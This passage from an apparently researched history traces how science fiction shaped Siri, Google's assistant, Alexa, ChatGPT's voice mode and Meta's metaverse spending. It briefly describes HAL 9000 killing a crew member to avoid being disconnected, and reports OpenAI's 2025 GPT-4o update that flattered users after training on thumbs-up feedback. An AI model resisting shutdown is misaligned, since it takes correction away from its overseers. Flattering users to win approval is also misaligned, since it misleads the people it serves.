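If a commissioned story had led to a profitable product, the company or its consultants would probably have described it in detail by now. Both have good reason to publicise a successful method, especially the consultants, who sell it. Private discussions may still have had effects that no outsider can trace. The clearest example of a purchase that followed a piece of fiction is still Raytheon's, which came after *Minority Report*, a film the company didn't commission.

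Critics suspect that the real purpose of these stories is promotion. In *Fake news often reads or looks on video, like weaponized design fiction*, Shenoy suggested to Sterling that companies use them to push the present towards the future they prefer. Tognazzini's account of his own fundraising supports this suspicion. He wrote that marketing and sales departments wanted "happy people basking in the warm glow of a computer that always works" and did not want to pay for a film about people struggling with a prototype.

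Practitioners reply that a sponsor's money doesn't determine a story's content. Tognazzini insisted as part of the deal that the bad side of *Starfire* stay in. Wong and Khovanskaya argue that because design fiction resembles the concept videos managers already commission, designers can use it to raise political questions those managers would never have put on an agenda. Their argument explains how criticism gets into a company, but outsiders still hear it only if the sponsor allows it. Sun's staff kept the unwelcome scenes in *Starfire*, but by Tognazzini's account the film was then withheld.

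## Talking assistants, from Apple's 1987 film to ChatGPT's voice

*Starfire*'s better-known predecessor was Apple's *Knowledge Navigator*, a five-minute film about a professor who talks to an assistant on his tablet. Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, ended a speech with it in October 1987 at Educom, a conference on computers in universities. Dubberly (2024), who was the film's creative director, lists *Starfire* in *Making Knowledge Navigator* among the films that other computer companies made afterwards. People who build voice assistants still mention *Knowledge Navigator*, but they talk more often about *Star Trek* and, at OpenAI, about the film *Her*.

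### What the stories specified

The computer in the original *Star Trek* (1966–1969) has no name and very little personality. Crew members say "Computer" from almost anywhere on the starship, and it answers their questions or carries out their orders.

Engineers tend to remember this computer as good at conversation. Benett Axtell and Cosmin Munteanu checked this against transcripts of the later series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in their University of Toronto paper *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*. Axtell read 69,355 lines of dialogue and sorted 1,372 exchanges with the ship's computers into types such as commands, questions and conversation. About 95 per cent of the exchanges were brief and functional, such as people in the lift saying "Deck Five" without "please".

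HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is more like a colleague. HAL runs a spaceship, plays chess with the crew and speaks in a calm, friendly voice. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills one of them and refuses to let the other back into the ship.

The assistant in *Knowledge Navigator* is Phil, a young man in a bow tie who appears on the professor's screen. According to Weber's *Secrets of Siri*, an article for the Computer History Museum, Phil tracks down a colleague by video, fends off calls from the professor's mother and finishes the professor's sentences.

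Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) takes the idea of a talking assistant furthest. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, installs an operating system that names itself Samantha and speaks in Scarlett Johansson's voice. Samantha sorts his email, remembers what he tells her, laughs, and has wishes of her own, and the two fall in love. He hears her through an earpiece and carries a small folding device in his shirt pocket so its camera can show her the street.

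Apple's team made Phil talk mainly to move the story along. In an account published by Dubberly Design Office (2007), Hugh Dubberly explained that his team had about six weeks and $60,000, and read *Neuromancer* and *True Names* as part of a few days' research. Without a talking agent, he said, the professor would have been "silent and pointing mysteriously at a screen". The team also thought viewers would see at once that the film was science fiction, since computers talked only in *Star Trek* or *Star Wars*. Talking computers let any scriptwriter turn silent work into dialogue, which may be one reason why fiction has so many of them. Their usefulness in scripts is not evidence that talking is a good way to work, and less than a year after the film John Walker was telling Autodesk that conversation was the wrong model for using a computer.

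Bud Colligan, who paid for the film out of Apple's higher-education marketing budget, wrote on Dubberly Design Office's website in 2011 that its purpose was to answer university customers who were saying that Apple had no vision. They liked it, he wrote, "even though it had nothing to do with our product strategy". Two weeks before the Macworld show in January 1988, Apple's head of products warned Sculley that he wasn't ready to announce the new strategy as planned. Sculley repeated the Educom speech instead, and the press hailed the film as Apple's new vision.

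The film may have affected products once it was famous. Weber writes that the tablet in it led to the Newton, Apple's pen-based handheld computer, and that people who cared more about the wireless assistant left in 1990 to start General Magic. Dubberly himself was more modest, calling the films "a sort of management tool" that suggested Apple had a vision, and saying they visualised existing ideas instead of inventing new ones.

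### Siri and HAL

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. According to Weber, *Knowledge Navigator* is set in the same year, and commentators enjoyed the coincidence. Siri's co-founder Tom Gruber had already shown the film in a keynote talk and called it a "brilliant piece of vision work".

But Siri came out of military research. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hired the non-profit institute SRI International to build CALO, an assistant that could learn on the job, partly to help commanders cope with too much information. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the programme at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. If a colleague dropped out of a meeting, CALO could work out from that person's role whether to cancel it, then find a new time and book a room. MIT Technology Review's *TR10* (2009), published a year before the Siri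 app came out, reported that Siri's founders traced their technology to this research.

SRI then chose the product by studying the market. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) describes a board that tested every proposal for need, approach, benefits and competition, and created three or four companies a year from more than 2,000 projects. Here, the need was for easier-to-use mobile data services. Dag Kittlaus, a former telecoms executive, convinced the board by building a demonstration that compared how SRI's assistant and its competitors, including Google, would handle the same problem.

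Siri's developers codenamed the project HAL, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but later dropped the name, Xconomy reported in 2010. A HuffPost history gives a slogan proposed at the founders' planning weekend in 2007: "HAL's back -- but this time he's good." HAL was therefore partly an example of what to avoid. When the app came out in 2010, users who asked it what had happened to HAL got the reply "I don't want to talk about it."

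Siri's personality also drew on fiction, or at least on how novelists work. Kittlaus, a science fiction reader who later set out to write a novel, worked with the designer Harry Saddler on a backstory and a "dry wit" for the assistant. But job applicants had to read a nonfiction book, *The Unfinished Revolution*, in which the MIT professor Michael Dertouzos argued that computers should serve people and not the other way round. New employees put a photograph of their greatest inspiration on their desks, and co-founder Adam Cheyer chose Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse.

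The original Siri did more than the one Apple released. It connected to 42 web services and could book a table or call a taxi. It had a model of things in the world and how they are related, so "thriller" meant a kind of film, and a restaurant had a cuisine, an address and a price range. This let it guess what someone wanted from a few words, even if it misheard the rest, whereas most earlier programs had tried to understand a sentence by working out its grammar. Apple added a voice and more languages but disconnected most of the outside services, and iPhone users could not reserve a restaurant table through Siri until 2012.

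Something like Siri would have arrived without HAL or Phil. J.C.R. Licklider and Bob Taylor, who funded much early American computing research, described a networked assistant called OLIVER in 1968. Start-ups sold telephone assistants called Wildfire and Portico in the 1990s. In 2009 Verizon signed a deal to put Siri on its Android phones, but Apple cancelled the deal when it bought the company that made Siri.

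### Google and the *Star Trek* computer

Two months after Apple launched its version of Siri, the blog Android and Me reported that Google was working on a competitor codenamed Majel, after Majel Barrett-Roddenberry, the voice of *Star Trek*'s computer. Digital Trends' *Google prepping Siri competitor, codenamed 'Majel'* said that Google had not confirmed the report. Because the codename came from an anonymous leak, it is weaker evidence than Amazon's "Fiona", which a historian of the company learned about from people who had worked on the Kindle.

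Matias Duarte, who was in charge of Android's user experience, used *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* to describe what Google wanted to build (MacRumors, 2011). The *Star Wars* robot C-3PO, he said, "messes up and makes jokes". Google's approach was more like *Star Trek*: "It's not that there's a personality, it doesn't have a name, it's just 'Computer.'" Siri had a name and told jokes, so the comparison also let Duarte present Google's lack of both as a matter of principle.

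Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search rankings, made the most explicit claim when he told an audience in Texas in March 2013 that the destiny of Google's search engine was to become the *Star Trek* computer, "and that's what we are building". The reporter for Slate (2013) had heard such remarks from Google since 2010 and had taken them for marketing, but Singhal told him that the search team used the series in its own discussions. Someone might point out that "Captain Kirk never pulled out a keyboard to ask a question", and the team would conclude that it had to improve speech recognition. When the reporter asked Tamar Yehoshua, a director of product management, whether there was a roadmap for search, she answered, "Our vision is the Star Trek computer."

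This is good evidence of a shared long-term goal, because several people described it while the work was going on. However, it comes from what managers chose to tell a journalist, not from an internal document. Singhal's memories also seem to have moved closer to his product. In *The Science Fiction Behind Search*, a 2011 essay for a Google publication, he recalled watching the crew beam down to planets, scan their surroundings and talk to aliens, but didn't mention the ship's computer. The following year, in Google's *Building the search engine of the future*, he wrote that the computer was what he had dreamt about as a child in India. Both accounts may be true, but by then his product gave him a reason to remember the computer.

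He connected the dream to the Knowledge Graph, a database of more than 500 million people, places and things that let Google answer a question directly instead of listing pages. Google had other reasons to build it. Larry Page, its co-founder, had long described the perfect search engine as one that understands exactly what you mean and gives you exactly what you want, and small phone keyboards made typing searches harder.

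Singhal predicted that within three years people would rely on Google's *Star Trek* machine at least twice a day, and that within five they would wonder how they had ever searched the old way. Five years later, most people still searched by typing keywords.

### Amazon's Echo

Amazon's case is better documented. WBUR's *The Prime Effect* interviewed Brad Stone, the company's historian, who had obtained a drawing that Jeff Bezos made with his assistant Greg Hart in late 2010. It shows a voice computer much like the one Amazon later sold. Bezos and Hart had already thought of a mute button and the problem of connecting a device with no keyboard to a wireless network.

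The drawing shows who wanted the device and when, but the link to *Star Trek* comes from later interviews. In 2016 Bezos told a conference that the long-term aim was to make something like the computer in the series. According to Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo*, he and his friends played *Star Trek* every day as boys and argued about who got to be Spock, Kirk and the computer.

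In Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon's Alexa* (2016), David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, said the "soul" of the Echo was a small device that used the power of the cloud to "replicate the Star Trek computer". Teams at Amazon propose a product by writing its press release as though it were already finished, and managers decide whether customers would want the product. Limp didn't quote the Echo's press release, so it isn't clear whether it mentioned the series.

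He said the project began with Amazon's existing technology rather than with television. Machine learning was working well in the company's product recommendations, and its cloud business was growing fast. Managers asked teams across the company what they could build with both if they assumed unlimited storage. *Star Trek* gave the Echo team an example of what such a product could be.

That picture affected the design more than most of the stories companies cite. The Echo had no screen, sat in the room instead of in a pocket, and woke when someone said its name. In 2017, Limp called the *Star Trek* computer Alexa's "north star", and VentureBeat reported that Amazon was encouraging the team to add things the ship's computer could do. By then, owners could choose "Computer" as the wake word. Amazon chose the usual word, "Alexa", partly because the hard sound of the X makes it easier to detect.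 Limp also connected it to the ancient library at Alexandria.

Stone says that Bezos wanted a personal assistant that could do everything, and considered calling it Samantha, after the witch in the television comedy *Bewitched*. His engineers wanted something practical that they could finish, such as a music player, and the two sides compromised. Bezos's interest in science fiction sustained the ambition, and probably the budget, but his staff decided what would be ready in 2014.

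The series also brought people to Amazon or helped keep them there. Rohit Prasad, who led Alexa's scientists, told Amazon that as a boy in India he would search for a television on which to watch *Star Trek*, and that the show's computer made him want to build one. Heather Zorn, another Alexa executive, prefers *Star Wars*. These profiles are publicity, and Amazon had good reason to collect stories about *Star Trek*.

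### From commands to conversation

The first engineering problem was to pick up speech from across a room, where a voice arrives faint and mixed with its own echoes, the television, and any music the device is playing. The Echo had seven microphones. A sound reaches each one at a slightly different moment, so software can shift the signals and add them to strengthen a voice from one direction and partly cancel other sounds. The software can also subtract the device's own music. The device sends speech to Amazon's data centres for recognition only after a small program on the device detects the wake word.

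Speech recognition software is trained on recordings, and Amazon had few recordings of people talking in real rooms. Janet Slifka, a speech scientist who joined in 2012, told WBUR that Amazon rented houses and apartments, at first around Boston, and paid a stream of people to read from a script there. Prototypes hidden under cloths recorded them, and nobody told them what the recordings were for. By 2014 the programme had increased Amazon's store of speech data by a factor of 10,000. Bezos didn't know about the programme at the time. His own prototype had recognised his speech so poorly that he told it to shoot itself in the head, which engineers heard when they reviewed the recordings.

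Understanding the words was a separate problem. *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) describes the original Alexa as a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules that turned what people said into actions. Given "set a timer for ten minutes", a system like this picks the timer function and fills in the number. This works well for requests that someone at Amazon has anticipated, but badly for a remark such as "I can't see, turn it all on", which doesn't mention lights.

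Conversation also requires memory. In 2013, Google's search could sometimes work out that "his wife" meant Michelle Obama if the previous question had been about Barack Obama. Four years later, according to VentureBeat, Limp told a conference that Amazon still had to "invent the concept of short-term and long-term memory" for Alexa, and that the *Star Trek* computer was perhaps many decades away.

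OpenAI released ChatGPT five years after that. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, so it can handle sentences that no programmer foresaw. It also receives the earlier conversation with each new question, which largely solves the problem of identifying who "his" refers to. None of this came from work on voice assistants, and Amazon was unprepared for it.

Putting such a model into Alexa was difficult. A light switches on only if the software sends it exactly the right instruction, and the models of the time sometimes made instructions up. Amazon's recordings were also less useful than they looked, because customers had learned to speak in short commands, which one former scientist called "Alexa language". The team had to generate artificial conversations to train the model on. Amazon demonstrated a talkative Alexa in September 2023, but former employees told Goldman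 that it had not met the company's own standard for release. They also blamed a shortage of chips and rivalry between departments. Amazon said their information was out of date.

Language models have since become much better at operating other software. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, Willison (2024) was struck by how close the AI companies' latest demonstrations had come to Phil, the assistant in Apple's film. Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of Alexa, in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later.

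### What people asked Alexa for

By 2024 more than 500 million devices had Alexa, and people mostly used them to set alarms and check the weather. Amazon had hired 10,000 people, and a former senior employee recalled worrying that they had made only "a smart timer", according to Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. That figure includes Kindles, doorbells and a home robot as well as the Echo, so people outside the company can't tell how much of the loss came from Alexa.

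Amazon sold its Echo speakers at cost or below and expected to earn the money back when people shopped by voice. An internal estimate called "downstream impact" credited each device with what its buyers later spent elsewhere on Amazon. This made sense for the Kindle, since its owners buy e-books, but it was much less reliable for the Echo, and two teams could count the same Prime subscription. Former employees said that voice shopping never brought in much money. In November 2022, when Amazon began laying off staff in the division, a Fortune newsletter writer (2022) said his household used its Echo only to play music, set timers and announce parcels.

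In Axios' *Where Amazon wants to take Alexa* (2021), Limp had called the computer in *Star Trek* "very conversational". Axtell and Munteanu's count of its exchanges, presented the same year, suggests that it is not. They also found that the crew's requests closely matched what people ask Alexa for, such as music, room temperature and hot drinks. On this evidence, Amazon had come closer to the *Star Trek* computer than its executives thought. But nobody on the *Enterprise* pays for the computer or buys anything through it, so the series gave Amazon no guidance on how to make money from one.

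Alexa+ is Amazon's attempt to fix that. Ars Technica's *Alexa's survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) gives the price as $20 a month, or nothing extra for Prime members, whose subscriptions start at $15. Prime costs less than Alexa+ alone, so few people have a reason to buy the assistant separately. That will make it hard to tell whether Alexa+ earns anything, which was also the problem with downstream impact.

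### *Her* and ChatGPT's voice

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a single word on X, "her". In a blog post the same day he wrote that the new voice mode "feels like AI from the movies".

ChatGPT had been able to talk since September 2023, but it used three models in a row. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote a reply and the third read it aloud. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the second model received only a transcript, which didn't show whether the user was laughing or crying. GPT-4o processed sound directly. It answered in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person does, and could laugh, sing or sound excited. In the demonstration, it joked with OpenAI's staff in a warm female voice called Sky.

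Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI withdrew the voice within a week, and on 20 May Johansson published a statement. She said Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, because he thought her voice would be comforting to people, and she had refused. She said he contacted her agent two days before the demonstration to ask her to reconsider, but OpenAI went ahead before they could talk. She was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at how similar Sky sounded, and she took Altman's post as a sign that the resemblance was deliberate.

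OpenAI replied that Sky was another actress using her natural voice, that it had never meant to imitate Johansson, and that it had cast the actress before Altman approached Johansson. The dates support the last point. OpenAI said it chose five voices from more than 400 applicants and recorded them in June and July 2023. The Washington Post, which reviewed documents and recordings, reported that the actress was hired months before Altman contacted Johansson. The actress's agent said that nobody at OpenAI had mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

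The evidence shows that Altman wanted the actress who voiced Samantha while OpenAI was preparing the product, and asked her twice, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built Sky to copy Samantha. He had also said publicly that September that the film's idea of how people would use AI was "incredibly prophetic". His post dates from the launch, so it doesn't document the planning. *Her* gave him a way to explain the product in one word, and possibly a goal. OpenAI would have added speech without the film, since Siri and Alexa had already made people used to talking to computers, and Google showed its own talking assistant the day after OpenAI did.

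The film became relevant again on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users in their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong. In training, a model gets a score for each answer and learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a part to the score based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and this weakened the part that had been limiting flattery. Some of the company's testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial seemed to like it.

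Even without that update, many people were fond of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Altman acknowledged that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than to earlier kinds of technology. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT. About 0.1 per cent of users, or several hundred thousand people, still chose it on a given day. OpenAI retired it on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, and some users took the timing as an insult.

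OpenAI is also planning hardware. In May 2025 it agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a company founded by Jony Ive, who had led the design of the iPhone. Press reports described a pocket-sized device with no screen that would be aware of its surroundings, much like the one in Theodore's shirt pocket. OpenAI has not said that the film was the model. It said in a court filing in early 2026 that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027.

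### Tools and companions

Duarte's contrast between "Computer" and C-3PO is also useful for talking assistants. A company that wants to build the *Star Trek* computer will make different decisions about nearly every part of the product than one that wants to build Samantha.

| Decision | Tool, like the *Star Trek* computer | Companion, like Samantha |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A generic word | A name of its own |
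| Voice | Neutral, the same for everyone | Warm, adapts to the user's mood |
| Typical exchange | One order or question | Open-ended talk |
| Memory | Whatever the task requires | The user's life and past conversations |
| Sign of success | The task is finished | The user comes back to talk |
| Upgrade | Users get better answers | Users may feel they have lost someone |

Real products mix the two. Siri was built to do errands, but its founders thought it would succeed only if it was also funny. Alexa has a name and a stock of jokes. Pressman (2019) found in *How Star Trek Inspired More Useful Computers* that Alexa, when asked to open the pod bay doors, gives HAL's refusal and then adds that it isn't HAL and "we're not in space".

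The more an assistant is designed as a tool, the less it needs to talk. Amazon estimated in 2022 that Alexa started more than 30 per cent of its smart-home actions without a spoken request, for example by turning off a kitchen light that someone usually turns off at ten, and the company counted this as progress. A companion would fail if it went silent, and its maker has a reason to lengthen conversations and please the user in each one. The flattering update shows what can happen when a company trains on users' approval in each conversation.

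Axtell doubted that people want their machines to talk as much like humans as possible. The people who protested in 2025 plainly did want that, though they were a small share of ChatGPT's users. Because a single assistant now has to serve both groups, OpenAI has let people choose among several personalities, as Siri's founders had once hoped to do.

The makers of these products took the voice and the intimacy from *Her* and left out most of the rest of the story. Samantha argues with Theodore rather than flattering him, and she sends his letters to a publisher without asking. Late in the film he learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people while she talks to him, and is in love with 641 of them. ChatGPT talks to far more people at once, but nothing in an ordinary conversation reminds the user of that. At the end, Samantha and the other operating systems outgrow human company and leave,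 and Theodore goes to find a friend whose own operating system has left too.

Jonze also left out the control a company has over its assistant. The company that sells Samantha hardly appears after she is installed, never raises its price and has no say in when she leaves. OpenAI, by contrast, decided how GPT-4o should behave, changed its mind twice about keeping it, and chose the date it would stop.

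## The metaverse as company strategy, 2012 to 2026

Meta, formerly Facebook, has lost about $100 billion since 2019 on the division that makes its headsets and virtual worlds. That is roughly four times what Amazon lost on Alexa and its other devices from 2017 to 2021. Many of the people who started Meta's effort loved science fiction, but Mark Zuckerberg, who funded it, gave his colleagues business reasons for it.

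### Oculus and Magic Leap

Palmer Luckey built his first virtual reality headset in 2010, as a teenager in his parents' garage. In 2011, Ernest Cline published *Ready Player One*, a novel set in a ruined world in the 2040s. Its characters put on visors and gloves to enter the OASIS, a virtual universe where they play, work and go to school. In August 2012, Luckey raised $2.4 million for the Oculus Rift headset on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

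Luckey liked *Ready Player One* so much that every early Oculus employee received a copy, according to Road to VR's *‘Ready Player One’ Book Sequel Coming November 24th*. Cline, who visited the company for book signings, told Fortune (2015) that the staff called it "like required reading for new employees". He stood to benefit from the claim, but he was describing a practice current at the time, and other reporting also mentions the gift of the book. He also said that people at Oculus had named the novel as one of their main reasons for going into virtual reality. That may well be true of those who joined later, but Luckey can't have got the idea from the novel, since he had a working prototype before it came out.

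Magic Leap, a Florida start-up, was developing augmented reality (AR) glasses, which lay digital images over the wearer's view of a real room. In December 2014 it hired Neal Stephenson, who wrote *Snow Crash*, as chief futurist. ArtsJournal's *How The Virtual Reality Industry Is Looking At Science Fiction* reports that it also hired other science fiction and fantasy writers. Google had led a $542 million investment two months before Stephenson joined, so his hiring can't explain that money. Magic Leap released its first headset in 2018 for $2,295 but couldn't find enough buyers. Two years later it cut about half its staff and turned to business customers.

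### Zuckerberg's reasons in 2015

Facebook bought Oculus in 2014. The press put the price at $2 billion, though PocketGamer.biz's *Facebook wanted to buy Unity game engine* gives $3 billion. In public, Zuckerberg presented virtual reality as a richer way of sharing. People had moved from text to photos, and OVRNews' *Sharing VR Experiences 'Will Become the Norm', says Zuckerberg* reported that he expected sharing immersive experiences to "become the norm".

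Zuckerberg gave senior executives other reasons for the investment in a private email of 22 June 2015, *VR / AR strategy and One* (Zuckerberg, 2015). The journalist Blake Harris obtained the email for a history of Oculus, and Road to VR's *Leaked Zuckerberg Email Reveals Facebook’s XR Strategy* cites sources who called it authentic. It has since appeared among the documents in the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta.

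Zuckerberg expected virtual and augmented reality to become the next major computing platform after the phone in about ten years. He listed three business goals:

- The strategic goal was to depend less on Apple and Google, which controlled the phones that people used Facebook on. The sooner a new platform arrived, the shorter this period of weakness would be, so he wanted to speed up its arrival as well as win the market.
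- The brand goal was to look innovative, which would help Facebook hire the best engineers. He thought virtual reality could do this better than artificial intelligence, which was "not yet tangible".
- The financial goal was to earn money from apps and from the services that many apps share, such as identity, payments, advertising, an app store and a marketplace for avatars. He thought the headsets themselves would be hard to turn into a large business.

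He also wanted to buy Unity, whose software many developers use to build 3D games. He argued that if Facebook owned Unity, Apple and Google would need Facebook's cooperation, and no hostile rival could buy it first. "A few billion dollars is expensive, but we can afford it," he wrote, though Facebook never bought the company.

Zuckerberg doesn't mention a novel or use the word "metaverse" in the published text of the email. By contrast, when John Walker proposed Autodesk's cyberspace project in 1988, he told his colleagues which science fiction he had in mind. Zuckerberg's omission is only weak evidence that fiction didn't influence him, particularly since one recipient, Brendan Iribe, ran Oculus. But the reasons Zuckerberg gives are enough to explain the spending without any influence from fiction. Google, Sony, Valve and Microsoft were also working on headsets at the time, so the industry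 would have had them without Facebook. The email also makes *Ready Player One* an odd book for the company to embrace, because the novel's villain is a corporation that wants to take over the OASIS, charge for entry and fill it with advertising.

The word "metaverse" was already in use inside Oculus. John Carmack, its chief technology officer, had talked of building cyberspace when he was at id Software, but by February 2015 he was more cautious. UploadVR's *John Carmack's Epic 2015 Letter To Oculus VR Leaders* published an email, which it could not verify, in which he was glad that Oculus had dropped a plan for a "major staff-up to 'build the Metaverse'". The plan would have given fifty new developers "a completely hand-wavey and abstract application". He wanted Oculus to learn to make decent small programs first, and to bring in things people already liked, such as *Minecraft* and films.

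If the email is genuine, it is evidence from the time that a novelist's term became the basis for a staffing plan. It also suggests a weakness in Stephenson's Hieroglyph Theory, which holds that a shared picture of the goal helps engineers coordinate. Everyone at Oculus had a picture of the finished world in the Metaverse, but fifty developers couldn't tell from it what to build first.

### Facebook becomes Meta

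Zuckerberg announced the new name on 28 October 2021. He hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce. The plan included a virtual home, the social world Horizon Worlds, meeting rooms called Horizon Workrooms, an expensive new headset and, later, AR glasses. Much of the presentation was film of people using products that did not yet exist, as in Apple's *Knowledge Navigator*.

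In Stratechery's *An Interview With Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, Zuckerberg said he expected devices at two main price points. Meta already sold the cheaper Quest 2 to consumers, and in October 2022 it launched the $1,500 Quest Pro, aimed largely at work.

Zuckerberg said the name "Meta" came from the Greek word for "beyond". Stephenson wrote on Twitter the next day that there had been "zero communication between me and FB" and that they had no business relationship, apart from the company's use of his word "metaverse". In 2022 he co-founded a company, Lamina1, to help build an open metaverse.

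Critics suspected that Zuckerberg wanted to draw attention away from the internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had just given to the press. That may have affected the timing, but he had set out the strategy six years before. Carmack, by then a part-time consultant, told the same conference that he had argued against every metaverse project the company had tried to start.

Investors and other companies also took up the word. In June 2021 Roundhill launched a metaverse fund under the stock-market symbol META, which it later gave up to Zuckerberg's company. The fund was based on an index by the investor and essayist Matthew Ball. Microsoft said in January 2022 that its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard would supply "building blocks for the metaverse". The bank Citi estimated that the metaverse could be worth $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030,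 assuming it became the next version of the internet.

A report that Meta commissioned in 2023 claimed that the metaverse could add $760 billion to the American economy by 2035. Zuckerberg used forecasts of this size to justify Meta's spending on the metaverse, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). Such forecasts estimate how much a market might be worth if people wanted the product, but they were easy to mistake for evidence of demand.

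Zuckerberg did not need to convince his shareholders, because he controls most of the votes. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Meta has warned his share of the votes could fall to about 53 per cent if he has to sell stock to pay a proposed tax. The founder of a smaller company, or a manager at Autodesk, would have had to show results much sooner.

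### Losses and users

Meta reports the results of its hardware division, Reality Labs, separately from those of its social networks.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| 2026, January to September | 1.3 | 12.8 |

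The losses total about $101 billion. The 2026 row combines losses of $4.03 billion in the first quarter, $4.6 billion in the second and $4.13 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), which also gives Meta's forecast of losses of $18 billion to $19 billion for the whole year and about $15 billion for 2027. If the forecast is right, the annual loss will shrink in 2026 for the first time in the series.

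This money also paid for Reality Labs' smart glasses and long-term AR research. Meta doesn't publish separate accounts for them, so nobody outside the company can say what Horizon Worlds cost.

User figures for Horizon Worlds are patchy. In February 2022 Meta said that Horizon Worlds and a related app for live events had 300,000 monthly users. That October the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000. Meta had lowered its year-end target from 500,000 to 280,000. Most visitors did not come back after the first month.

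### The retreat of 2026

In December 2025 Meta confirmed that it was moving some of its investment from the metaverse to AI glasses and other wearables. The following month it closed three virtual reality game studios it had bought, made deep cuts at a fourth, and announced that it would end Horizon Workrooms and its headset business for companies, according to UploadVR's *Meta CTO Explains Layoffs & Strategy Shift*. It laid off about a tenth of Reality Labs, which Fortune (2026) says had roughly 15,000 staff.

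In March the company announced that Horizon Worlds would leave its headsets and become "a mobile-only experience". Days later, after fans complained, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that existing virtual reality worlds would stay for the foreseeable future. Luna (2026) writes in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that only worlds built with Meta's newer software would leave the headsets. In September Meta said that most of Horizon Worlds would move to Horizon Create, an app for making and playing games on a phone. The Quest Pro, the headset of the 2021 plan, will get its last new features in early 2027.

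Zuckerberg has not given up on headsets. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* quotes him telling investors in October that Meta would ship new virtual reality devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", and would "pace this aspect of our investment more" to deliver "personal super intelligence first".

### Why so few people stayed

One explanation is that headsets are uncomfortable. Many people feel sick when they see movement that their inner ear doesn't sense. Carmack wrote in 2015 that Iribe was like the head of a sailboat company who always got seasick. Headsets are also heavy. A Quest 3 weighs about 515 grams. The Meta VR Glasses, due in spring 2027, weigh about 100 grams because the computer sits in a separate puck at the end of a cable. They will cost $1,299.99, so they could sell poorly even if weight matters to buyers.

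Discomfort probably kept many people from buying a headset, but Carmack doubted that it mattered as much as his colleagues thought. He had spent more hours in his own version of *Minecraft* than in any other virtual reality program except one for watching films, even though it was "terrible from a comfort position". The Horizon Worlds figures support him. Its visitors in 2022 already owned a headset and had chosen to put it on, so neither price nor weight explains very well why most of them didn't return after a month.

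Bosworth attributed the layoffs to weak demand, saying virtual reality was "growing less quickly than we hoped". Apple avoided the word "metaverse" and sold the Vision Pro mainly for work and films, but it too had trouble finding buyers. *Apple Laid Off Around 100 Staff Working On Vision Pro* (Heaney, 2026) cites a report that Apple had largely shut down the headset's gaming team. Apple's difficulties suggest that Meta would have struggled even if it had pitched virtual reality differently.

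The troubles of smaller companies in 2026 are harder to interpret, because Meta had been the industry's largest backer and its retreat was partly a cause of the slump as well as a response to it. Mighty Coconut, which makes the popular game *Walkabout Mini Golf*, laid off staff twice that year. Its founder, Lucas Martell, blamed the diversion of "funding, hardware and press attention", according to *Walkabout Mini Golf's Developer Downsizes For The Second Time This Year* (Johnson, 2026).

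People do want shared three-dimensional worlds. Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, has more than 100 million visitors a day, nearly all on phones, computers and consoles. Stephenson wrote in 2022 that he hadn't foreseen how video games would develop when he wrote *Snow Crash*, and that they had made billions of people comfortable moving through three-dimensional places on a flat screen. Roblox's popularity supports the view that Meta copied the wrong part of the novel, treating the goggles as essential when people valued the games and the company of other people. Bosworth came close to agreeing in March 2026, when he said that "most of the consumer and creator energy" was already on mobile, according to Windows Report's *Meta to Discontinue Horizon Worlds VR on Quest, Goes All-In on Mobile* (2026).

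Another version of this argument is that Zuckerberg wanted to own the services everyone else would depend on, which no company does in the novel. That is a reasonable objection to Meta's plan, but Meta's ownership probably didn't drive users away, since a single company also owns Roblox.

Meta's management may have made things worse. Road to VR's *Meta CTO* reports that Bosworth admitted the metaverse effort had led to a "lack of focus" on the Quest that hurt its users. He had run the division since 2017, so the admission went against his own interest.

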